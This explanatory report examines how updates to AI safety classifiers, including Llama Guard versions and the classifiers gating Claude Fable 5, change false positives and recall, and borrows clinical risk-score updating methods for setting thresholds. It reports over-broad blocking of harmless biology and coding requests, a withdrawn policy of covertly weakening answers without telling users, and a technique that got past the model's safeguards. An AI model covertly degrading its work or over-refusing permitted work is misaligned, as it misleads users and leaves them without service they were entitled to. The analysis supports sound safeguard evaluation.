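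Version 3's own card lists an F1 of 0.939 and a false-positive rate of 4.0% for English responses, but version 4's card lists 0.53 and 14% for the same version 3 model. Meta had changed its in-house test, the way it averages the results, or both. A deployer who took each version's F1 from its own card would see a fall from 0.94 to 0.61 and conclude that version 4 was much worse, although Meta measured an improvement of eight points, from 0.53 to 0.61. Scores from two release notes are comparable only if they come from the same test.

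Kang and colleagues gave four generations of Llama Guard the same test. They highlighted the Instagram results because Meta owns Instagram and the two lists of harms are similar. The table gives F1 scores, with the 8-billion-parameter model standing for version 3. The last column counts the categories, out of 23, in which F1 fell from the previous version:

| Version | Average | Hate speech | Category R9 | Categories that fell |
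|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.769 | 0.774 | – |
| 2 | 0.485 | 0.620 | 0.691 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.575 | 0.777 | 0.673 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.605 | 0.734 | 0.605 | 10 |

The average rose with every update, and so did the number of categories that got worse. In R9, each version did worse than the one before. Some of the other declines are small enough that they could be noise, but the largest ones in the last update are not. F1 fell from 0.679 to 0.554 in one category and from 0.700 to 0.592 in another.

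On hate speech, recall barely changed between versions 3 and 4, from 66.8% to 67.2%, so the lower F1 must come from false positives. The figures imply that precision fell from about 93% to 81%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe items, that corresponds to a rise in the false-positive rate from about 5% to 16%. Kang and colleagues deliberately made the safe items difficult, so the rate on ordinary posts would be lower, but a forum that discusses racism would contain many similarly difficult posts.

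The items based on Spotify's rules show even more clearly how an average can hide opposite changes. From version 3 to version 4, average F1 rose only from 0.642 to 0.646, but eight categories improved and eight got worse.

The largest losses were on requests that would break European regulations. On items based on the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, Llama Guard's recall was 60% for version 2, 25% for version 3 and 3% for version 4. A deployer who found in testing that version 2 caught most such requests would have had good reason to use it, but after two upgrades it would have missed almost all of them. Meta never offered Llama Guard as a compliance tool, and its privacy category covers only part of the law, but deployers can come to depend on abilities that the provider doesn't test and may not know about.

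Kang and colleagues suggest that training on new risks makes a guardrail worse at common ones. The results fit this explanation, but Meta changed the base model, the training data and the category list between versions, so they can't show which change was responsible. The test items are also synthetic, and nobody has matched the losses to complaints from deployers. Still, the results give deployers a reason to test each category their product uses, including any outside Meta's list.

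Developers who use Mozilla.ai's guardrail library can't switch from *Llama Guard* 3 to version 4 by changing the model's name, even if they only classify text. The library lets developers call different guardrails in the same way, but its *Llama Guard* page lists version 4 as "deliberately not supported". Version 4 also processes images, which requires different software.

### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable generally available model, on June 9, 2026. Classifiers check what users ask it and what it writes. If one detects a risky request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable Claude model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Updating a classifier can therefore change which model answers a deployer's customers.

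Anthropic sets these classifiers to catch some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through, and calls this the safety margin. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it writes that the margin for cybersecurity was much larger than in any earlier launch. In biology it went further and blocked almost all queries. It explained that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build, and users in other fields would have had to wait. Deployers moving from an earlier Claude model therefore got more false positives from the first day. Anthropic disclosed this but didn't publish a rate.

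Anthropic was less open about another safeguard. The programmer Simon Willison drew attention to a passage describing it in the system card, the safety document released with the model. When Fable 5 detected work on developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make its answers less effective, for example by altering the prompt, rather than fall back to another model, and would not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

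The effect on those few organizations could be large. If they sent no more requests than others, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer. They may well be heavier users, which would lower the share. The estimate also counts every request the safeguard affects, without separating out the legitimate ones.

A hidden intervention removes the deployer's main means of noticing a mistake. Deployers can log, count and complain about harmless requests that a guardrail blocks, but they are likely to blame a weakened answer on the model or their own prompt. Anthropic reversed its policy of hidden limits after a day of protests from researchers and developers. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the company's apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.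 Flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, and Fortune (2026) reported that the API would return a reason. Deployers can count those reasons before and after each later update. There is no public count of harmless requests that received a weakened answer while the limits were hidden.

The next update made the classifier stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way of prompting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Anthropic restored access on July 1 with a newly trained classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier would also flag harmless requests more often during "routine coding and debugging tasks".

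Anthropic was unusually clear for a provider that the update would make its product worse for identifiable customers, but it gave a number only for the benefit. A software company that used Fable 5 for debugging couldn't tell whether to expect one extra fallback in a thousand requests or one in ten. Anthropic also didn't publish how many attempts the 99% figure was based on, or whether recall on other attacks had changed.

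Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. Customers were therefore getting false positives so that Anthropic could block something that wasn't very dangerous in itself. Anthropic argues that a wide margin gives protection in depth, because an attacker who gets past its edge is still some way from anything harmful. That may justify the false positives, but nobody outside the company can judge without knowing how frequent they are.

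The third update, by contrast, made the safeguards less restrictive. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes how the company rewrote its rules for which biology content to block, with advice from experts, and then retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology should now mostly reach Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back to another model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

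For most deployers with biology questions this was an improvement, and the size of the fall shows how many requests the first classifier had diverted. However, the 85% measures only the fall in fallbacks, and Anthropic doesn't give the false-positive rate before or after the update. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 requests in a test and the new one diverts 150. The new one passes at least 850 that the old one stopped. If all 850 were harmless, recall hasn't changed, but if 10 were harmful, the update introduced 10 new misses and the fall would still be 85%. The update may also have introduced new false positives, because some of the 150 could be requests that the old classifier passed.

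Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology research, but it doesn't give a recall figure or the size of the test. It has good reason not to publish the test prompts, which could help an attacker, but publishing recall for the old and new classifiers would reveal much less. A deployer can measure how an update changes its own fallbacks by sending the same biology questions before and after. It can't realistically collect enough dangerous questions to measure recall, so it depends on the provider for that.

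## Deciding how much to change: methods from clinical risk scores

When a safety classifier makes too many mistakes, its provider usually retrains it, which can change any of its decisions. Medical statisticians can make smaller changes to clinical risk scores, formulas that estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure. Doctors use these scores to advise patients, and often offer treatment to everyone above a cut-off. As patients and treatments change, the predicted probabilities become less accurate, and statisticians have to decide how much of the formula to change.

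How much to change a risk score depends on whether its calibration, its discrimination, or both have drifted. Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed rates. In a well-calibrated score, about 30 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the score ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. It is usually measured by the c-statistic, which is the same as AUROC for a yes/no outcome. A score can lose calibration and still rank patients as well as before, in which case a small repair is enough.

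### Five sizes of update

Most of these scores come from logistic regression. The formula multiplies each predictor by a coefficient and adds the results to a constant, the intercept. This gives the log-odds of the outcome:

L = log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_q x_q

Here p is the probability, the x's are the q predictors and the β's are the coefficients. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a review of 70 guidance papers, found that they commonly recommend recalibration, revision and extension. Recalibration comes in two sizes, so with the option of leaving the score alone there are five choices:

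| Step | New log-odds | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No change | L | 0 |
| New intercept | a + L | 1 |
| New intercept and slope | a + bL | 2 |
| Revision | a + bL + d₁x₁ + … + d_q x_q | q + 1 |
| Extension | the same, plus a term for each new predictor | q + 1, plus one per new predictor |

A new intercept corrects a score that is too high or too low overall. If a is −0.5, a risk of 20% becomes 13% and a risk of 60% becomes 48%. The slope corrects predictions that are too extreme (b below 1) or too cautious (b above 1). With a slope of 0.74 and no change of intercept, 90% becomes 84% and 10% becomes 16%. In a revision, each predictor gets its own correction, and its coefficient changes from β to bβ + d. (Re-estimating every coefficient from scratch comes to the same thing, which is why the table counts q + 1 numbers.)

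Recalibration can't improve discrimination, because every patient keeps the same place in the ranking, as Martin, Mamas and colleagues (2017) point out in *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models*. If the ranking is the problem, only revision or extension will help. The reporting guidance in *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* therefore advises researchers to measure how the old model performs on the new data before they update it.

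For a product with a cut-off, changing the intercept is equivalent to changing the threshold, because flagging inputs where a + L is at least T is the same as flagging those where L is at least T − a. All the changed decisions therefore go in one direction. If the update lowers the scores, decisions can only change from flagged to passed, so every negative flip is a missed harmful input. If it raises them, every negative flip is a false positive. A deployer who knows that the provider has only recalibrated the scores knows which kind of mistake to look for.

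A new slope also moves decisions in one direction at any single threshold, but it can move them in opposite directions at two different thresholds. Suppose a product blocks inputs that score at least 80% and sends those that score from 20% up to 80% to reviewers. With the slope of 0.74 from the example, it blocks fewer inputs, because blocking now requires an old score of at least 87%, and it sends more to reviewers, because an old score of 13% is now enough for review.

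Revision changes how inputs rank by score, so it usually flips decisions in both directions, and no threshold on the old scores can reproduce the new decisions. A retrained safety classifier is an extreme case because the provider has re-estimated millions or billions of coefficients.

These rules hold for yes/no outcomes. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017) found in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* that with three or more categories, recalibration can also change the ranking. A provider that adjusts the scores for "violence" and "self-harm" separately can change which is higher for a given message without retraining the model.

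### An IVF score whose coefficients changed sign

In *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth*, Ratna, Bhattacharya and McLernon (2023) tried three of these steps on a score that predicts a couple's chance of having a baby through IVF. The score was based on UK treatments between 1999 and 2008, and about 3,000 people a month use the online calculator built on it and a companion score. On 91,035 women who started treatment between 2010 and 2016, its c-statistic was 0.68 and its calibration slope was 0.74, which means the coefficients needed to shrink by about 26%. Its predictions were too low for couples with poor prospects and too high for couples with good prospects.

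The table shows how each step changed some of the coefficients. A positive number raises the predicted chance of a birth. ICSI is a form of IVF in which a technician injects a single sperm into the egg.

| Predictor | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICSI instead of standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male-factor infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |
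| Failure to ovulate | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.139 |
| No previous pregnancy | −0.077 | −0.077 | −0.057 | −0.143 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |

The new slope multiplied every coefficient by about 0.74. Revision shrank some coefficients, enlarged others and reversed the sign of two.

Consider two couples who differ only in that the second has male-factor infertility as well as another cause. Suppose the first couple's chance in a given cycle is 30%. With the original coefficients, the second couple's chance is 27.9%, and with the recalibrated ones it is 28.4%. With the revised ones it is 31.1%, so the couples have changed places. If a clinic treated only couples above a cut-off, one that fell between the two couples would now exclude the first couple and admit the second. (Ratna and colleagues say that clinics shouldn't use the scores to exclude anyone.)

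The c-statistic hardly registered any of this, slipping from 0.68 to 0.67.

It isn't clear that the revision was worthwhile. Predictions matched observed birth rates in nine of ten risk groups after recalibration and in all ten after revision. But Ratna and colleagues compared the two on the data they had used to fit them, which favours revision because it adjusts more coefficients. They also had to estimate two predictors statistically because the UK regulator had stopped collecting them. For the companion score, which couples use after their first embryo transfer, they judged recalibration to be the best of the three methods.

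### Letting a statistical test choose the step

Ratna and colleagues chose how much to change by looking at calibration plots. Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a more formal method for yes/no outcomes, called the closed testing procedure. It picks the smallest update that fits the new data about as well as a full revision.

The comparison uses the likelihood, which is the probability that a model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. A revised model always fits the data used to revise it at least as well as a recalibrated one, because it has more numbers to adjust. The statistician therefore checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain, using this statistic:

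2 × (log-likelihood of the revision − log-likelihood of the smaller step)

The procedure has three stages:

1. Compare the revision with the original score. If the improvement isn't significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Compare the revision with a new intercept. If the improvement isn't significant, use the new intercept and stop.
3. Compare the revision with a new intercept and slope. If the improvement isn't significant, use those. Otherwise, use the revision.

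For a score with eight predictors and a 5% significance level, the statistic has to exceed 16.9 at the first stage, 15.5 at the second and 14.1 at the third. If the statistic is 40 for the revision against the original score but only 12 for the revision against the original with a new intercept, the statistician changes only the intercept. Because every update has to pass the first stage, the chance of changing a score that was still correct stays at about 5%.

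The choice can be unstable. Al-Farra, de Mol and colleagues (2021), in *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI*, applied the procedure to two scores that predict death soon after heart-valve implantation, using data from 6,177 Dutch patients, of whom 280 died. The procedure selected a new intercept for the French score, FRANCE-2, and a revision for the American one, ACC-TAVI. When they repeated it on 1,000 random resamples of the same patients, it selected revision 958 times for ACC-TAVI. For FRANCE-2, it selected a new intercept only 339 times and revision 628 times. Resampling repeats some patients, which can make a large change look better supported than it is, but a provider that sees a split like the one for FRANCE-2 should still treat the choice as uncertain.

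### How much data a larger change needs

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested the effect of updating a score many times in a row. They built a score to predict death within a year of a lung transplant, using data from 2,853 US patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009. For the 10,948 patients who had transplants from 2010 to 2015, they updated the score on each quarter's data and tested it on the next quarter's. Each quarter had an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths.

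They compared five strategies. The table gives results for quarterly updates. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. The last column shows AUROC when each update used the latest eight quarters of data instead of one.

| Strategy | Updates made | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope | AUROC, eight quarters |
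|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.603 |
| Closed testing | 12 | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.600 |
| New intercept | 24 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.608 |
| New intercept and slope | 24 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.607 |
| Revision | 24 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.602 |

With one quarter of data, the revised score ranked patients worse than the original did. A slope of 0.02 means the revised predictions had almost no relation to the real differences in risk. Revision did poorly because it re-estimated 15 numbers from about 60 deaths, or four per number. In seven of the 24 quarters, no patient had one of the risk factors, so its coefficient couldn't be estimated. With eight quarters of data, there were about 32 deaths per number, and revision did almost as well as recalibration but never better.

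Closed testing didn't prevent the problem. It selected revision in five of the 24 quarters, and its ranking got worse as a result. But it made half as many updates, which matters if each one needs a regulator's approval or disturbs the people who use the score.

Two features of the study favoured recalibration over revision. The death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2%, the kind of change a new intercept corrects. The original score was also weak. Predicting 13.2% for every patient would have given a Brier score of 0.115, better than the original score's and almost as good as the best update's, so the score did little to rank patients by risk and left revision little to improve. The study's timing was unrealistic, because a hospital wouldn't know the one-year survival of one quarter's patients when the next quarter's arrived.

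Van Calster and colleagues reached a different result with more data per coefficient. They updated a model for women whose early pregnancy doesn't show on ultrasound. The model predicts whether the pregnancy has failed, is in the womb, or is ectopic, meaning outside the womb and potentially dangerous. The original model used data from only 197 women, 12 of whom had ectopic pregnancies. For the update, they had data from 1,422 later patients at the same hospital and 873 at another.

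Closed testing favoured refitting the model in both hospitals, with strong evidence (p < 0.0001 at every stage), but refitting improved the Brier score only slightly more than recalibration did. At the first hospital, the score was 0.172 with no update, 0.158 after recalibration and 0.157 after refitting. At the second, the scores were 0.286, 0.267 and 0.266. Recalibration alone achieved more than 90% of the improvement at each hospital.

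The study shows how a large sample can make a small improvement statistically significant. Van Calster and colleagues still defend refitting, because it should make individual predictions more accurate on average, but they recommend it only when the smallest outcome category is large enough. As a rule of thumb, that category should have at least ten cases, and preferably 20, for each coefficient. Refitting the pregnancy model, which had six coefficients, therefore required 60 to 120 ectopic pregnancies, and the hospitals had 128 and 126. By the same rule, the lung-transplant score had far too few deaths per quarter.

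The order of comparison also works for neural networks, but the rule and the likelihood test don't apply directly, since these networks often have more parameters than training examples. A provider can compare the old classifier with a new threshold against the retrained one, on data not used to fit either, and release the retrained one only if it performs better by a margin set in advance. The margin should reflect the burden on deployers of decisions that change in both directions, which a significance test leaves out.

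### A new heart-risk score at an old cut-off

Heart disease provides the best-documented case of decisions that depend on a score. From 2013, US guidelines used the Pooled Cohort Equations to estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for most people with a risk of at least 7.5%. In 2023 the American Heart Association published a replacement, PREVENT, built on data from more than three million people. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function. Its estimates are much lower because the old equations overestimated risk.

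Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024) used a national health survey to estimate what would happen if doctors switched to PREVENT and kept the cut-off at 7.5%. In *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, they estimated that the number of US adults taking statins or advised to take them would fall by 14.3 million, from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. Over ten years, this and a smaller fall in blood-pressure treatment could lead to 107,000 additional heart attacks and strokes. The Hospitalist reported that a second team estimated 17.3 million people would lose eligibility for statins.

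The fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million is only 17%, but the total includes people who already took statins or qualified for another reason, such as diabetes. The number whose eligibility depended on the score alone fell by 74%, from 19.3 million to 5.0 million. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* found a similar fall of 78% among 36,430 patients of one US clinic network who weren't taking statins. An overall count can also understate the effect of a safety classifier's update if blocklists or other rules would have caught many of the flagged inputs anyway.

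Almost everyone whose recommendation changed would have lost it. About 37,000 people would have gained one, an estimate based on four people in the survey. PREVENT was a new model with new coefficients, but at the old cut-off its effect looked like a simple downward shift in scores. It also ranked people differently, but the much larger fall in scores hid this.

In March 2026, new US cholesterol guidelines adopted the PREVENT equations and lowered the main cut-off to 5%. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) applied the old and new rules to 6,098 people who had been followed for about ten years. The c-statistic was 0.730 for the old equations and 0.727 for PREVENT, yet 29.4% of people moved to a different risk category. At the main cut-off, 506 people lost a statin recommendation and 215 gained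 one, a net change of only 291.

Their counts also show who these people were:

| | Had a heart attack or stroke | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the recommendation | 25 | 481 | 506 |
| Gained the recommendation | 12 | 203 | 215 |

The event rate was 4.9% among those who lost the recommendation and 5.6% among those who gained it, so the two groups had about the same risk. In classifier terms, the update caused 228 negative flips (25 new misses and 203 new false positives) and 493 positive ones. The comparison is loose, because advising a person with an 8% risk to take a statin isn't an error just because that person stays healthy. But it shows that a new cut-off can bring the number of flags close to its old level without flagging the same people.

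A single cut-off also does not restore the balance between groups. Diao, Buckley and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* that PREVENT alone would have removed 10.4 million recommendations and that the lower cut-off brought back 7.4 million, leaving a net loss of 3.0 million. The share of men with a recommendation fell by 4.0 percentage points, while the share of women rose by 0.6. The share fell more among Black adults (4.3 points) than among white adults (1.5 points), probably because the old equations had used race as a predictor.

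The guideline committee chose its cut-offs both by keeping the number of people above them steady and by going back to the evidence on who benefits. According to a summary in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), the new lowest cut-off of 3%, from which doctors may consider a statin, covers about as many adults as the old one of 5% did. The summary also cites trials in which statins did more good than harm for people with a ten-year risk of 3% or more. Khan and Eaton, in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, list the new cut-offs as 3%, 5% and 10%, replacing 5%, 7.5% and 20%. The new main cut-off of 5% doesn't closely match the old one of 7.5%; HCPLive's *11 million American Adults Eligible for Statin Therapy for ASCVD* (2025) reported that 4% would have.

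The 2025 blood-pressure guideline stayed closer to its predecessor, adopting PREVENT with an adjusted threshold and otherwise similar rules. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people eligible for treatment hardly changed.

The cholesterol guideline also changed the policy. It now allows statins for adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is low but whose 30-year risk is at least 10%. When these optional recommendations are counted, eligibility rose instead of falling. Spitz and colleagues estimated that 11.2 million more adults became eligible, Diao and colleagues estimated 20.8 million in their 2026 analysis, and the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) gives a figure of nearly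 25 million. These estimates differ mostly because the survey samples represented populations of different sizes. The eligible share of those populations rose by 14, 12 and 11 percentage points, respectively.

A provider that changes its model, threshold and policy together could report the effect of each change separately, as Diao and colleagues did for the model and the cut-off. Otherwise, a deployer who sees more flags can't tell whether to move a threshold, rewrite a rule or complain about the model.

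### Measuring how much of the old ranking survives

The negative flip rate depends on the thresholds used for both versions, so it is hard to tell whether an update has changed the ranking or only shifted the scores. *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility* (Ötles, Denton and Wiens, 2023) proposes a measure that needs no threshold, called rank-based compatibility. It uses every pair of patients in which one had the outcome and the other didn't. Rank-based compatibility is the share of pairs the old model ranked correctly that the new model also ranks correctly.

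In their example, 11 patients form 30 such pairs. The old model ranks 26 correctly, so its AUROC is 26/30, or 0.87. The new model ranks 28 correctly, so its AUROC is 0.93. It keeps 25 of the old model's 26 correct pairs, so compatibility is 25/26, or 0.96. The new model fixes three pairs and breaks one, but AUROC shows only the net gain of two.

The two AUROCs set a lower limit on compatibility. The new model ranks a share of 1 − AUROC(new) incorrectly, and in the worst case the old model had ranked all of those pairs correctly. That gives:

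compatibility ≥ (AUROC(old) + AUROC(new) − 1) / AUROC(old)

In the example, the limit is 24/26, or 0.92. If both models have an AUROC of 0.98, compatibility can't fall below 0.98. Even a small drop in compatibility therefore deserves attention when the classifiers are accurate.

Recalibration leaves compatibility at exactly 1, because no pair changes order. Ötles and colleagues give an example in which both models rank every patient perfectly, but the new model keeps half, three-quarters or all of the old model's correct decisions, depending on its threshold. Together, the two measures can separate the causes of a regression. If many decisions flip, a new threshold will probably undo most of the damage when compatibility is close to 1, but not when it is low.

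Like AUROC, the measure doesn't change when all the scores shift by the same amount, so it can't replace a check of the operating point. It also gives every pair equal weight, whereas a guardrail with a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on the order of a few high-scoring inputs. A provider could address this by counting only pairs that include one of the highest-scoring benign inputs.

Ötles and colleagues also trained models to preserve the old ranking, by adding a penalty for each pair of patients that the old model ranked correctly and the new one didn't. They tested this on hospital records, using data from intensive-care patients' first 48 hours to predict which of them would die. Compared with choosing among ordinary updates, the penalty raised compatibility by 0.019 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.035) without a significant loss of AUROC. The gain is modest, and they didn't test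 whether doctors made better decisions as a result.

### Where safety classifiers differ from risk scores

Attackers study safety classifiers to find ways past them and reuse whatever works, which patients don't do with risk scores. If a new jailbreak scores below most benign prompts, recalibration won't change that ranking, and a threshold low enough to catch it would also flag most benign traffic. Providers therefore need to retrain classifiers more often than hospitals need to revise risk scores. Old data are also less useful to providers. Adding data from earlier patients made the revised lung-transplant score more stable, but last year's prompts contain few examples of this month's attack.

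The definition of the outcome a classifier predicts can also change. The 2026 cholesterol guideline changed who should get a statin but not what counts as a heart attack. When Anthropic rewrote its rules for blocking biology questions, some requests that had counted as harmful became acceptable. Blocking such a request was correct under the old rules but is wrong under the new ones, so a provider has to relabel its test set before it can count negative flips or compare the fit of two versions. It should also separately report the decisions that changed because of the new rules, since deployers may have relied on the old decisions.

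The largest difference between clinical risk scores and safety classifiers is that hospitals eventually find out what happened to their patients. A provider rarely learns whether a blocked request would have led to harm, and nobody may ever look at a harmful request that the classifier passed. Labels come from reviewers, who mostly see flagged inputs. A provider that recalibrates on those labels alone learns about the classifier's false positives but almost nothing about the harmful requests it missed.

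Medicine has a milder version of this problem because doctors act on the scores. They prescribe statins to people with high scores, which prevents some heart attacks and makes the scores look too high. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* found that PREVENT underestimated risk in people who weren't taking statins, and that the older PCE equations were more accurate for them. Some of the apparent error in the old score may therefore have been an effect of treatment.

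A provider can reduce the problem by labelling a random sample of all traffic, including what the classifier passed, but this is expensive. Van Calster and colleagues cite advice to have at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category when checking a model. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a provider would need to label 100,000 to 200,000 random prompts to find that many harmful ones. Benign prompts are plentiful, so a provider can usually reset a threshold to keep the false-positive rate steady long before it knows how recall has changed.

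## Resetting the threshold after an update

If an update has shifted a classifier's scores, a deployer can usually restore the old false-positive rate by choosing a new threshold. This requires only the new version's scores on a large set of benign inputs, with no retraining or harmful examples. A provider can do the same for all its customers before a release. A new threshold doesn't change how the model ranks inputs.

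### Finding the new threshold

Suppose a product should flag 0.1% of benign inputs. The deployer can find the right threshold for the new version in four steps:

1. Collect 128,000 recent benign inputs and divide them at random into two equal sets.
2. Score the first set with the new version.
3. Sort these scores from highest to lowest and put the threshold at the 64th, since 64 is 0.1% of 64,000.
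4. Score the second set and count the inputs that reach the threshold.

The first set can't reveal a mistake, because 64 of its inputs will reach the threshold regardless of the classifier's quality. In the second set, the count varies by chance, and anything from about 41 to 87 is consistent with a correct threshold. A count of 150 would indicate a fault, such as formatting the inputs differently in the two runs. If the second set comes from a later week, the test also shows whether the deployer's traffic is changing.

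Tied scores can make the target rate impossible to reach. If 500 of the 64,000 inputs share the highest score, no threshold can give a rate between zero and 0.8%. Guard models that score almost everything at zero or one have this problem.

A deployer who keeps the benign inputs from the last calibration can check whether a reset is necessary by scoring them with the new version and counting how many reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim propose a similar check for probes.

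### How many benign inputs it takes

Let p be the intended false-positive rate and n the number of benign inputs. The measured rate varies by chance, and about 95% of the time it falls within two standard deviations of the true rate, which is a margin of 2√(p(1 − p)/n). When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so the margin is about 2√(p/n). If the deployer wants the margin to be no more than a fraction r of the rate itself, then:

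2√(p/n) = rp, which gives n = 4/(r²p)

Berlin derives this rule and applies it to common targets. For example, getting within 25% of a 0.1% rate requires n = 4/(0.25² × 0.001) = 64,000. The true rate should then be between 0.075% and 0.125%.

| Intended rate | Within 50% | Within 25% | Within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |
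| Expected false positives | 16 | 64 | 400 |

The last row is the same for every target because np, the expected number of benign inputs that score above the threshold, equals 4/r². A rate ten times lower therefore needs ten times as many benign inputs to produce that number. The rule also assumes that the inputs are independent. Thousands of inputs from one customer's template give much less information than the same number of unrelated inputs.

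Even with enough data, the true rate of flagged benign examples will be above the target about half the time, because chance errors can make the measured rate too low or too high. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and chose the lowest threshold for each that flagged no more than 5% of the benign examples. Only about half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%, and cross-validation did no better.

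Their remedy is a slightly stricter threshold. It leaves m benign inputs above it, where m is the largest number that satisfies:

P(m or fewer of the n inputs score above a threshold whose true rate is p) ≤ 5%

With 64,000 inputs and a limit of 0.1%, m is 50 instead of 64. Recall drops slightly, but the deployer can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%. The method needs at least 299 benign inputs for a limit of 1% and 2,995 for a limit of 0.1%, and at those minimums the threshold has to be the highest benign score. The method suits a deployer who has promised customers a maximum rate. A deployer who only wants to keep the review queue the same size should aim for the target itself.

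### Which benign inputs to use

The sample-size rule covers only chance error, and using the wrong kind of benign input can cause larger errors than using too few inputs. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models. They used 200 instructions from Dolly, a curated dataset, to set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts, then applied it to prompts from real chatbot users. On ToxicChat, one collection of these prompts, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, or 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended rate. On a second collection, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model flagged more than 5%.

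By the rule above, a threshold set for a 5% rate on a sample of only 200 should keep the actual rate below about 8%. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on equally small sets of real prompts, the rate stayed lower, so the kind of prompt caused the higher rate, rather than the small sample. A provider that resets thresholds on a curated benchmark after each update could therefore give every customer a threshold that is too low.

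Real traffic has the opposite problem, because it contains harmful inputs that nobody has noticed. These tend to have the highest scores, so they push the threshold up. If 48 of the 64 highest-scoring inputs in the first set are harmful, only 16 benign inputs reach the threshold. The true false-positive rate is then 0.025%, a quarter of what the deployer intended, and recall is lower than it could have been.

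Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found this loss of recall consistently across nine datasets. Deleting all the highest-scoring inputs causes the opposite problem, a threshold that is too low, because some of those inputs are benign. Bashari et al. instead have a person label a small number of the highest-scoring inputs, such as 50, and remove only the harmful ones.

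To set a single threshold, a reviewer can label inputs from the highest score down until they have found 64 benign ones. The score of the 64th benign input is the new threshold. If one in 1,000 of the set's 64,000 inputs is harmful, the reviewer has to label at most 128.

The deployer should also record which inputs produced the threshold, because a different sample would have produced a different threshold. *Population-Calibrated Graph Screening at 835-Million-Address Scale, with Label-Free Transfer to New Chains* (2026) describes a system for screening blockchain addresses, in which applying a threshold from a sample to the full population changed the number of alerts by thousands. It advises that "threshold provenance must travel with the threshold".

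### Why better-calibrated probabilities don't help

In release notes, "better calibrated" usually refers to probability calibration, which means, for example, that about 80% of the inputs that score 0.8 are harmful. False-positive-rate calibration means that a given threshold always flags the same share of benign inputs. A classifier can have either one without the other.

Calibration depends on how common harmful inputs are. Suppose a guard model is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark that is half harmful. Among inputs that score 0.8, four are harmful for every benign one. On traffic with one harmful input in 1,000, that ratio would be four harmful inputs for every 999 benign ones, so a score of 0.8 would mean a 0.4% chance of harm. The share of benign inputs that score at least 0.8 would stay the same.

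To calibrate probabilities, a provider also needs labelled harmful inputs that resemble future attacks. Cisco points out that the harmful examples in a training set come from past attacks, and that attackers change tactics when detectors improve. Benign traffic is more plentiful and changes more slowly, so a false-positive rate is easier to measure and maintain.

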